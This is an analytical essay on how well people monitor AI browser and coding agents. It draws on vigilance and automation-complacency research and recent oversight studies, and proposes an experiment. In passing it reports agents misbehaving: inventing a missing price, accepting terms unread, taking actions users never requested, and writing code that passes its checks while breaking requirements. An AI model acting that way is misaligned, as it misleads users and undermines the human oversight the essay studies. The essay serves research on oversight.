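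The 1992 report appears to describe the first of these experiments, with 24 participants, and gives more detail. The pointers on four gauges wavered around the middle of their scales. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one pointer shifted away from the middle. Usually the software detected the fault, turned on a red warning light and fixed it within four seconds. When the software missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key. After that the fault corrected itself, so participants who missed it saw, at most, a pointer return to normal.

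For one group, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults for half the group and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, the reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ reliably in how many of the software's failures they caught. In every later ten-minute block, the group with changing reliability did better. Its detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the software off, so participants had to handle all 16 faults in each block. The constant-reliability group then improved but did not catch up.

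The number of failures can't explain this. Over the ten blocks with the software on, each person in the group with changing reliability had to catch 45 failures. Each person in the constant group had to catch either 20 or 70, which also averages 45. Those with 70 did not do significantly better than those with 20, but there were probably six people at each level, so the experiment could have missed a fair-sized difference.

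Parasuraman and colleagues had expected monitoring to depend more on whether the automation's reliability stayed constant than on how high it was. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people often form a view of a device when they first encounter it and then stop revising it. Software that is consistently good or consistently mediocre gives them no reason to reconsider. An agent that makes mistakes only on unusual websites might therefore keep its user more alert than one that makes the same number spread evenly across all tasks, but the experiment did not involve websites or anything similar.

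In the constant group, the result looks more like an immediate drop in detection than a vigilance decrement, although it is often grouped with the latter. Both groups had detected faults at similar, high rates during ten minutes of practice without the software. Once the software took over, the constant group's rate was low and stayed low. The gap between the groups grew largely because the other group improved.

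The instructions may have caused part of the drop. During practice, participants gave equal attention to all three tasks. The experimenters then told them that the software would monitor the gauges and that they should focus on steering and fuel, but also that they should supervise the software because it was not completely reliable. Anthropic similarly advises users of its browser agent both to stay alert and to focus elsewhere.

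Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the software's reliability was constant. With similar gauges and software, people monitored poorly only when they also had something else to do.

Another experiment in the 1992 report, also with 24 participants, shows how much people can overlook in a short period. Software took over one of the three tasks in ten-minute blocks and occasionally made a small slip, such as letting the steering target drift. People reported half of the slips in steering, 40 percent in gauge monitoring and a quarter in fuel management. Only six people supervised each task. They had to remember the slips until the block ended, and the experimenters didn't ask after every block, to avoid prompting them to look for slips, so people may have noticed more than they reported. Still, ten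 minutes left little time for vigilance to decline.

### One failure in half an hour

Software that misses at least two faults in 16 is much less reliable than an airline would accept. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) used more realistic automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. One group did all three flight tasks, a second only monitored the engine display, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task.

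The group with three tasks monitored for the single failure less well than people who looked for engine faults without automation. More of the group caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten, and the same was true of people doing the simple task. But the group that watched only the engine display caught it equally well early and late.

Each person either caught the failure or missed it, so the decline is a difference between the shares of people who caught early and late failures. Nobody's attention was tracked over time. Measuring such a difference precisely takes a great many people. An experiment with a few dozen participants would usually miss a drop from 80 percent catching an early failure to 70 percent catching a late one. The finding that people who watched only the engine display did "equally well" is therefore compatible with a modest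 decline.

Still, the pattern makes sense. The simple task gives people little to look at or think about, so their attention drifts. The engine display gives them more to look at, as did the multi-source displays in Adams's experiments, where people also showed little or no decline. When people also have to steer and manage fuel, those tasks compete with the engine display for their attention.

This would also explain a result that at first seems to contradict it. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The more mentally demanding the monitoring was, the worse people did at it. They were all already busy flying the aircraft, so a demanding display was an extra burden.

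Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions. Unlike in the earlier simulator experiment, higher reliability made monitoring worse, probably because the two studies tested different ranges of reliability. The 1992 report compares software that caught 56 percent of faults with software that caught 88 percent, and neither would inspire much confidence. Bailey and Scerbo included realistic levels, which "severely impaired" monitoring. People also trusted the more reliable systems more.

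Monitoring also deteriorated as participants became more familiar with the system. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), the dissertation behind this research, adds that the people who reported the most trust in automation and the most frequent use of it were worse monitors overall. This last finding is a correlation, and it may arise because people who dislike monitoring use more automation.

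In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) had 73 people monitor three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes in that time, a miss and a false alarm. Only 34 percent of participants, or about 25 people, caught the miss, while 67 percent caught the false alarm.

A false alarm gives the watcher something to check, but after a miss everything looks normal. A browser agent's mistake resembles a false alarm when the agent puts the wrong item in the basket, and a miss when it overlooks a notice.

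In the eye-tracking data, catching a failure seemed to depend partly on where people looked. Those who detected the failures looked longer at the center feed and returned to it more often. Those who detected the false alarm also moved their eyes in a more complex pattern in the two minutes around it. Noticing may have caused some of this, since a person who suspects a mistake looks around for confirmation.

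### A car that drives itself

People can lose vigilance even when monitoring is their only task, as an experiment with a simulated self-driving car shows. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people sit in the simulator for 40 minutes while the car steered itself and kept its speed. Their only job was to look out for hazards, which were cars that had stopped at a junction with their front ends jutting into the lane, while other cars had stopped safely.

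Detection of hazards fell "precipitously" during the drive, and people took longer to report the ones they did see. They also rated the job as demanding and stressful, and found it hard to stay engaged.

The simulated road task was close to a classic vigilance task. People judged each car by a small difference in position, as Mackworth's participants judged each movement by its length. A real motorway offers more variety and usually fewer cases to judge. The experiment is therefore better evidence that supervising a machine doesn't protect people from the vigilance decrement than evidence of how quickly an ordinary driver's attention fades.

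The drivers also had little reason to be complacent. The car was not supposed to handle these hazards, so it could not build up a record of handling them well. Drivers who stopped looking were probably tired, bored or overloaded, rather than convinced that the car would cope.

### Separating complacency from the decrement

Complacency and the vigilance decrement can look identical in a graph of detection against time. If a person misses a failure after watching a reliable machine for half an hour, the time on watch could have reduced their vigilance, or seeing the machine succeed could have made them complacent.

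In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) review research on complacency and on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's recommendations without checking them. They conclude that the two overlap, that attention is central to both, and that both depend on the person, the situation and the automation together. If so, telling people to be less complacent would address only the person, not the situation or the automation.

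The experiments suggest that rest can help distinguish complacency from the vigilance decrement. A break could undo some or all of the decrement in Mackworth's clock test. Complacency depends on what someone has come to expect of the machine, so a night's sleep should not remove it. The worsening that Bailey and Scerbo saw as people gained experience therefore fits complacency better, although boredom with a familiar experiment could also contribute.

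In the simulator, constant reliability harmed monitoring when people also had to steer and manage fuel, but not when they could give the gauges their full attention. The vigilance decrement, by contrast, can occur without a second task, as it did in the drivers.

A laboratory could also separate lapses of attention from complacency by varying the machine's reliability while holding time constant. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, a study from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, did this with 16 people supervising an automated system. The researchers expected a more reliable system to make people complacent and their minds wander more, but mind wandering was independent of reliability. A sample of 16 could be too small to detect a weak relationship, but the result suggests that lapses of attention are not simply complacency, and that a user's mind may wander even while watching an agent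 they don't trust at all.

Other evidence complicates the idea that complacency is too much trust. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students act as air traffic controllers for three half-hour periods. The students accepted aircraft into their sector and handed them on, while software helped to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would pass too close to each other. The software dealt with 24 of the 30 conflicts and failed on the other six, which the students had to find and resolve themselves.

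Every three minutes the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. They resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they felt more tired or more heavily loaded than usual, but more of them when they trusted the software more than usual. In an earlier study by the same group, rising trust had slowed people down. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that the states that predict performance have varied between studies, so a trust rating is a poor substitute for measuring whether people look.

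For half of the students, the software resolved conflicts automatically. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude and left the decision to them. The second group was faster to resolve conflicts that the software had missed. A browser agent resembles the first version because it acts without waiting, except at steps where it asks for confirmation.

Complacency mainly affects looking, one of the four steps between an error and its correction. A complacent user would recognise "Wednesday" as wrong but isn't checking the page when it appears. Automation bias can also affect the later steps, as when a user reads the date, doubts it and decides that the agent must have had a reason.

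### When checking less is sensible

Some researchers object to calling people complacent for checking a reliable machine less often, because the word implies that they should have checked more, and these researchers consider the behavior sensible. Looking at a gauge takes time away from flying, and each look is less useful if the gauge is rarely wrong. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) describes models of attention in which people weigh the value of information against the time and effort needed to get it, and notes that some theorists consider it adaptive to verify a historically reliable system less.

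On this view, a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. Suppose a sensible pilot looks at a gauge every 20 seconds because looking more often would make the steering worse. The pilot will miss about half of the faults that last ten seconds. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often the pilot should look and then show that the pilot looked less often.

In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice from software that was right 65 or 90 percent of the time. People decided faster and more accurately overall with the better software, which makes relying on it attractive, but they were also more likely to accept its advice when it was wrong. When people were shown in more detail how the software had reached its recommendation, they rejected good advice from the poorer software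 less often, but they still accepted bad advice from the better software.

In the flight simulator, a fault lasted ten seconds, so catching every one required a look at least every ten seconds, or about 60 looks in a ten-minute block. That is about 30 looks per failure caught when the software failed twice in a block, and fewer than nine when it failed seven times. Someone who weighed the effort of looking against the benefit of catching failures should have looked more often when failures were more frequent, and caught a larger share of them. But the two groups with constant reliability did not differ significantly, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people were adjusting sensibly to the failure rate.

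*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* uses a formal model that assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the simulator's tasks and finds the one with the lowest penalty. Under this model, the best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the software is. In data from an earlier experiment, people whose software had constant, high reliability used a pattern with a higher penalty than necessary, so by this measure they were not saving effort efficiently.

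That answer depends on how heavily the model penalizes misses and looking at the gauges. If the penalty for misses were low enough and the penalty for looking high enough, the best policy would be to ignore the gauges. The participants were also told to focus on steering and fuel, and they may have given that instruction more weight than the model does. So the objection remains a warning about how researchers infer complacency from misses, but the simulator data offer little support for it as a description of what people were doing.

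Another problem with the defence is that the user's evidence about the machine may be misleading. An agent that gets six orders in 100 wrong still has about a 5 percent chance of completing fifty in a row without a mistake. A user who has seen fifty good orders might reasonably conclude that the agent is better than average, but can't conclude that it never fails.

The user may also have missed some of the mistakes. In the experiment by Sibley and colleagues, trust fell among people who noticed the automation's failures and rose among people who didn't. To those who missed a failure, the automation seemed to have worked perfectly. If a user catches one error in three, an agent that is wrong six times in 100 will seem to be wrong twice in 100.

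This mistake affects some decisions more than others. A user deciding whether to keep watching with the same care is right to count only the two errors caught, because that level of care would miss the others anyway. But the four unnoticed errors also matter if the user is deciding whether to watch more carefully, or whether to let the agent order groceries at all. A user who reasonably stops watching because it achieves little may still be wrong to keep using the agent unsupervised.

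### Two kinds of user

Suppose two users each ask an agent to order groceries for Thursday. One watches the live view and does nothing else, while the other answers email and looks over now and then.

The first user is more likely to notice the wrong date. The simulator experiments with gauges alone suggest that someone with no competing work can monitor a fairly complicated display well for half an hour. A shopping page, with its changing products and prices, is more like those gauges than like a clock hand. However, the people in those experiments had practised with the gauges and knew exactly what a fault looked like, while people watching an agent often don't know what its errors will look like.

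People can also miss failures when they give the task their full attention. The drivers in the simulated car got much worse over 40 minutes even though they had no other job, and two thirds of the people who monitored the nearly perfect search feeds overlooked the one miss. This user will probably start at a higher level than the second user, but the decline could be anywhere from negligible to steep. It should be steeper if the agent does much the same thing for long periods, such as copying rows from one page to another, because people who watched a simple task got worse, while people who watched only the engine display did not.

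The second user's main problem starts at the beginning. Participants with other work often missed failures in the first blocks, and those whose software behaved consistently did not improve later. The agent's good record should make this user check it less often and carry that habit over to the next order. The experiments with highly reliable systems suggest that this user will pay even less attention if the agent improves.

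How much this matters depends on how long an error stays visible. Suppose the user looks at the browser view at regular intervals and immediately recognises any error on the page. The chance of seeing an error is then the time it stays on the screen divided by the interval between looks, up to 100 percent.

| The user looks over | Error visible for 2 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
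| Every 10 seconds | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Every 30 seconds | 7% | 67% | 100% |
| Every minute | 3% | 33% | 100% |
| Every 3 minutes | 1% | 11% | 33% |

These are upper limits, since a real glance takes in only part of a page. A small change in habit can also sharply lower the detection rate. A user who at first looks every 30 seconds but gradually slips to every three minutes goes from seeing two thirds of the 20-second errors to one in nine, without becoming tired or any worse at spotting a wrong date.

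A user who answers email in another tab while the agent works probably monitors it less well than the laboratory results suggest. Participants in the flight simulator had the gauges in a window beside the steering task, where a moving pointer could catch their eye. The email user can't see the agent's page at all and has to decide to go back to it. Reading email also leaves fewer pauses than keeping a target centered, so the user may forget the agent for minutes at a time.

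Confirmations help the second user more than the first because they regain the attention of someone who has stopped looking. In the flight simulator, the red light came on only for faults the software had found, and the green light stayed on through the ones it missed. A browser agent that stops before every purchase does so even when it has detected nothing wrong, which gives the user a chance to catch mistakes the agent missed. But the user then has to read the order summary with little memory of how the basket was filled. After a long run of correct orders, the user may approve a wrong one as readily as people accepted bad advice from software that was right nine times in ten.

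## What studies of people overseeing agents have found

As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have measured how people's detection of an AI agent's errors changes with the minutes they spend watching. Other studies of people overseeing agents, some with a live view, show that people miss many errors and suggest some reasons why. Some of these studies varied the order of their tasks, but none seems to report whether people caught fewer errors the longer they watched.

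Estimates of the vigilance decrement for a live browser view therefore still have to come from studies of people watching clock hands, gauges and simulated cars. The newer studies of people overseeing agents are more informative about how vigilant people are at the start and whether they watch at all.

### Three tasks at once on a live view

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology company used a browser agent much as people ordinarily would. The system, Magentic-UI, shows the agent's plan and a written log beside a live view of its browser. The user can take over the browser at any time, and the agent asks for approval before irreversible actions.

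Each person ran three tasks at once: putting a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, collecting every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and working out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts.

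The most common error in the aquarium task, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and made up an estimate. Three people noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents can get a different price. Only two people noticed this, one after a prompt from Magentic-UI and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

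The ten wrong results in twelve attempts reflect both the agent's mistakes and people's failure to notice or fix them, so they don't mean that people caught only two errors in twelve. Some people noticed a problem but didn't manage to fix it. The residency assumption is more informative because, like other omissions, it is hard to see on a screen.

In the one failed pizza order, the written log incorrectly listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it. The live browser view showed only two. Someone who follows an agent through a side panel instead of the page could likewise believe a wrong delivery date.

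Eight of the twelve participants said they would like to leave the agent running and do something else, largely because it was slow. One described mentally drifting away while such tools work and then wondering what had happened. The researchers gave participants three tasks at once to encourage multitasking, so the study can't show how well the same people would have watched a single order.

### Errors missed with no watching involved

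The same team then removed the live stream. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct. They had the agent's full log, screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and a summary in one of three formats. They judged wrong answers 23 times with each format and identified the error 9, 12 and 15 times (39, 52 and 65 percent).

Each format came with different questions, so the comparison between formats is weak. People missed between a third and three fifths of the errors, even though they spent an average of five to nine minutes on each wrong answer, including time thinking aloud, and nothing on the screen disappeared before they could read it. The most common reason they gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

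In a third study, again with twelve people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could easily have failed to detect a moderate gain in accuracy.

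None of these misses could have come from watching a moving display for a long time. Even if a company eliminated the vigilance decrement, some users would still read a wrong answer carefully and accept it.

### Watching a recording of Operator

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports an experiment on dark patterns in which the main task was watching. Dark patterns are designs that push people toward choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that favors the company. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks on websites with dark patterns and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator completing eight others. They could pause the recording at any point. Letting it play counted as approving Operator's actions, and skipping it counted as disagreeing.

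People avoided ten of the 16 dark patterns more often when overseeing Operator than when working alone. They avoided four equally often and two less often. This looks like good news for oversight, but Operator did much of the avoiding. In an earlier test on the same websites, it had avoided eleven of the patterns by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, the result depended much more on the person:

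| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults, such as a pre-ticked box | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage comes from about eleven people, so one person can change it by nine percentage points. Overseers could also avoid a dark pattern without noticing it. Many ended the task because Operator had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. That habit is useful, but at home it would leave the user with a half-finished order each time.

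Overseeing seemed to make people slightly less aware of what was on the page. Participants reported not noticing a dark pattern in 66 percent of cases when overseeing and 59 percent when working alone, a small difference for a study of this size. Their explanations are more convincing than the percentages. Several had followed the agent's cursor and looked only at the product Operator selected. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

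Eight people said they switched back and forth between Operator's written plan and the picture of its browser, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. This is direct evidence, though self-reported, that people trying to follow a live view miss brief events. Thirteen people also had to guess why Operator had made a choice, which left them less attention for judging whether it was right.

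The sessions lasted about an hour. The researchers varied the order of the tasks so that fatigue would not distort the comparison between working alone and overseeing. But the published rates combine early and late tasks, so readers can't use them to detect a decline over the hour.

### Seeing a risky action and letting it pass

Some oversight failures happen after the person has looked. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four oversight strategies. The strategies differed in how they divided work between person and agent and in how closely they involved the person while the agent worked.

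The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected them. The agent took fewer problematic actions under strategies based on planning, but people did not become correspondingly better at intervening once such an action was visible.

A company that counts only the problematic actions that get through might conclude that its users have become more vigilant when only the agent has improved. Suppose an agent takes 20 problematic actions in 100 tasks and the user stops half of them, so ten get through. With a better plan, the agent takes only ten and the user again stops half, so five get through. The user is safer because the agent took fewer problematic actions, but still catches the same share of them.

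Using interviews and other qualitative evidence, Chen and colleagues found that whether people intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment looked like it called for judgment. Risky moments often won't look that way on a live view. For example, an agent ticks a box to accept substitute products with the same small movement it uses to filter a list by price, so a user can see the tick, understand what the agent did, and still take it for a routine step.

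This is a failure to recognise the error, so neither watch mode nor closer attention to the screen would necessarily prevent it.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested what happens when the software makes sure that people look. In a simulated day, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or reject every action, while a second relied on an AI model to review them. A third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

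The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so the software still asked people about most of the excessive actions. Four rules per person implies a group of 35, who faced 245 excessive actions in total. Of these, 148 (about 60 percent) went through, including 133 that people had approved. The group that judged every action blocked about 20 percentage points more, which implies that roughly 40 percent still went through even when people were asked about each one.

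The participants didn't have to catch a brief event, and errors were common, at seven in 18. But approving an action that nobody requested differs somewhat from missing a wrong date, because some participants may have thought the extra action was helpful, and their own money and email were not at stake. Yan's result is better evidence that a prompt doesn't guarantee a refusal than of how many errors people fail to see.

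People can also notice a problem and choose to do nothing about it. In the aquarium task, one participant saw that the agent was not using the official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted it anyway. Two others had concerns about what Magentic-UI was doing but chose not to check. These failures occurred at the third of the four steps between an error and its correction, deciding to act.

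### How much people watch when nobody makes them

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 about the coding agents they used at work. The vigilance decrement can only affect people who are watching, and these developers rarely monitored an agent in real time. When they did, they mostly glanced at its log to see whether it was roughly following its stated plan.

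Participants had reasonable grounds for not monitoring their agents. Many divided a large job into small pieces before handing it over, so that the agent finished each piece quickly and they could check the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the lack of monitoring. Stepping in halfway was also of limited use. One developer found that a redirected agent didn't get back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

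The developers did notice some problems during a run, but through rough cues. If an agent took unusually long or needed an unusual number of turns, it had probably gone wrong. In a grocery order, a similar sign would be an agent going back and forth between the same two pages. This kind of monitoring would miss a wrong date, which causes no delay.

Developers can look away while the agent works because they can check the code afterwards. Some read every line before accepting it, while others let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Browser users can likewise correct a mistake that is still in the shopping basket, but they can't take back an email the agent has sent. The interviews cover a narrow group, since all 17 participants used agents regularly and 12 worked at Microsoft, which also employed the interviewers.

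Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), also with software practitioners, suggest that people watch an agent less as they gain experience and become more confident in it. They also watched more or less closely depending on the risk, the difficulty of the task and the time they had. One had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Because people were describing their own habits, the interviews show that they think they watch less, but don't measure how many more errors they miss as a result.

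### Four hundred short sessions

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did instead of asking them. Twenty people each completed 20 tasks with a browser agent called CowPilot. Ten of the tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and each person chose the other ten. The resulting 400 sessions are called CowCorpus.

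*CowPilot* (2025) describes a system that requires a human observer throughout a task. Sessions were very short, averaging 117 seconds for the standard tasks and about 86 seconds for the ones people chose themselves, including the time they spent working on the page. The agent took about five steps a minute, which is within the range of most current agents.

Guo and colleagues sorted the 20 people into four groups by how often and when they stepped in, how much they did, and whether they gave control back:

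- **Hands-off** users let the agent finish nearly everything by itself.
- **Collaborative** users stepped in selectively, relatively early, and returned control to the agent.
- **Hands-on** users stepped in often, usually later in the task, and took turns with the agent.
- **Takeover** users seldom stepped in, but when they did, it was typically late and they tended to finish the job themselves.

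The researchers set the number of groups at four beforehand, as the sorting method requires. With 20 people, a different number might have described them about as well. The useful finding is that people used the same agent in very different ways, from never intervening to sharing the work with it.

People stepped in to correct mistakes, to free an agent stuck in a loop, and to handle page elements it couldn't operate. Sometimes they stepped in because they had just realized what they wanted. Someone who asked for toothpaste might not mention a brand until the agent picked the wrong one. Watching therefore lets users add details they left out of the request, as well as catch errors.

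CowCorpus records interventions, but it doesn't count the errors that people should have stopped and didn't. A hands-off user's record would look the same whether the agent made no mistakes or the user missed all of them. This also makes the timing of interventions a poor measure of vigilance. Late interventions could mean that people were alert to the end, or that they had overlooked the same problem a minute earlier. Two-minute sessions also leave little time over which to compare early and late interventions.

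### Code that passed its checks

Only one of these studies allows a comparison of earlier and later performance, and it suggests that performance improved rather than declined. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In each round of three tasks, the agent wrote one correct solution, one that visibly failed the automatic checks, and one with a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the requirements.

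People found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. The rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, so any decline in vigilance over the session was outweighed by some other effect.

The most likely explanation is that participants learned what to look for. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how well their first three solutions had done. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Participants did extra checking on about 92 percent of tasks in the first round and 91 percent in the second, but in the second round their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better. Users of a browser agent rarely get a list of the errors they missed, so they have less opportunity to improve this way.

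The task also had people examine finished code at their own pace rather than wait at a display for something to happen. The increase is therefore not evidence that people can watch a browser stream without a decline.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where the checking failed. In 65 of the 71 cases, the person did more than run the required checks. In 40 they tested something relevant to the task's requirements, and in 35 the result exposed the defect. They recognised it in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26. Two more people found a defect in other ways. In one task, which involved a club member's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

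When a defect survived, people had therefore usually been doing things that a monitoring system would have counted as oversight. In 34 of the 43 such cases, they also rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. If asked whether they had checked an agent's work carefully enough, many users would presumably say yes, sincerely but wrongly.

A visible failure might make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may have been enough to restore their trust in the agent. But people had also fixed 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so the failure may not have raised their performance much. The one in 11 is the unusual result, and it rests on the least data, from only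 six people. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### The missing experiment

A simple experiment could measure the decline itself. People would watch an agent's live view for 30 minutes while it worked through a series of grocery orders, replayed from a recording so that everyone saw the same orders. In one order, the experimenter would have the agent choose Wednesday when the request was for Thursday. The error would appear in the third minute for half of the people, selected at random, and in the 27th for the other half. The wrong date would stay on the screen for the same number of seconds for both groups, and the experimenter would compare the share of people in each group who stopped the agent in time.

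Each request should appear just before its order begins. If people read all of the requests at the start, those in the late group would have to remember "Thursday" for 24 minutes longer. Any difference could then come from forgetting rather than vigilance.

Waiting for the agent to make its own mistakes would be more realistic, but the results would be harder to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents worked together. Half of the faults occurred within the first 18 percent of the run, and the visible symptom typically appeared after another 67 percent of the run. A natural error late in a watch is therefore often the consequence of an early one, and it may be easier or harder to see. Planting the same error early and late in the watch avoids this problem.

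One error per person is enough, and more would spoil the test, because someone who has just caught a mistake will probably watch the agent differently afterwards. There is a hint of this in the programming study. Molloy and Parasuraman used a single failure for similar reasons in their study of automation in a simulated cockpit. But each person then contributes only one hit or miss, so the experiment needs a lot of people.

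The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates in the early and late groups, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5 percent. The 0.84 sets the chance of finding a real difference of the assumed size at 80 percent (80 percent power). For a fall in the detection rate from 80 to 60 percent, the formula gives 81.2, so the experiment needs 82 people per group, or 164 in all.

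| Detection early in the watch | Detection late in the watch | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 82 |
| 80% | 70% | 294 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,094 |

The second row shows the average loss of 10 percentage points in Teichner's pooled studies, and the third shows the half of that loss that, according to his curve, occurs in the first 15 minutes. If browser users decline no faster than that, an experiment with 82 people per group would probably detect no decline, but that result would not show that vigilance holds steady. An experiment with 48 people, the number in Chen and colleagues' study, would detect even the fall from 80 to 60 percent only about one time in three.

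Eye tracking would help explain the misses. If a person never looked at the delivery date while it was wrong, they missed the error because they were looking elsewhere. If they did look at it, the experimenter could pause the recording and ask which day the agent had chosen, to separate the remaining causes.

In the programming study, gaze did not reliably predict whether someone would find a defect, but the gaze measures were averages over whole tasks, such as eye movements per minute. Whether someone looked at one line of text during a particular ten seconds is a simpler question, though looking at the line doesn't mean they checked it. *Attune* (2026), a study of people monitoring six robot video feeds, found that they paid sustained attention when they could tell what a robot was trying to do, and that their gaze became passive when they couldn't.

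People in the late group would also have seen many more correct orders before the error, so a lower detection rate could reflect complacency. To check this, a third group could take a short break just before the late error, since rest should reduce a vigilance decrement but not complacency. This would require 82 more people, or more than that if the break had only a partial effect.

The experiment could give some participants email to answer, since many users want to do other work while an agent runs. Testing whether their vigilance declines more steeply than that of people who only watch would require roughly 650 participants, about four times as many as the basic version, assuming the two declines differ by 20 percentage points. That is a large sample for a university laboratory but a very small one for a company with a popular browser agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026)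 recommends measuring the quality of oversight from people's behavior, as this experiment would.

Even the basic version would also estimate the starting detection rate. With 82 people in the early group and a detection rate of 80 percent, the estimate would be accurate to within about nine percentage points. It would probably be somewhat higher than the rate in home use, since people in an experiment know that someone is interested in how well they watch.

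## Whether brief sessions escape the decline

An agent may finish a grocery order before the user's vigilance declines much. Users can rely on this only if sessions are short, detection stays high through the opening minutes, and attention recovers between sessions.

### How long a session lasts

Figures for session length range from under a minute to several hours. OpenAI told users of ChatGPT agent that tasks usually took 5 to 30 minutes, and its help page still listed that range in June 2026. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reports that tasks in the Atlas browser tended to stop after a few minutes when reporters tried it in 2025. OpenAI has since promised that ChatGPT Work can "stay with a project for hours if needed".

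GPT-6 Astra needed about 90 seconds for everyday desktop tasks in the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues. On the longer set, it took 15 minutes at a high reasoning setting and 21 minutes at a higher one. A weaker model can take a long time even on simple tasks. Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged more than eight minutes on the everyday tasks at its low setting because it kept repeating actions that had failed. In real use, pauses for a sign-in or a confirmation would add to these times.

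Data from actual users exist for a more general agent, Perplexity Computer, which people use mostly for research and for producing documents and other files. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) found that it worked for an average of 26 minutes per session. The median was about nine minutes, so a minority of very long sessions raised the average. The sample is unusual because it includes only sessions that began with a request the same user had also typed, almost word for word, into Perplexity's search product. The users were early adopters, and three of the four authors work for Perplexity (PPC Land, *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*).

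Coding agents also work mostly in short stretches, with a few very long ones. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

From these figures, I estimate that sessions last roughly a minute or two for a simple errand with a fast agent, and 5 to 30 minutes for more involved work, though none of the figures is a direct count of browser sessions in late 2026. The longer range overlaps with the period in which laboratory participants got worse.

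### How much of a session people watch

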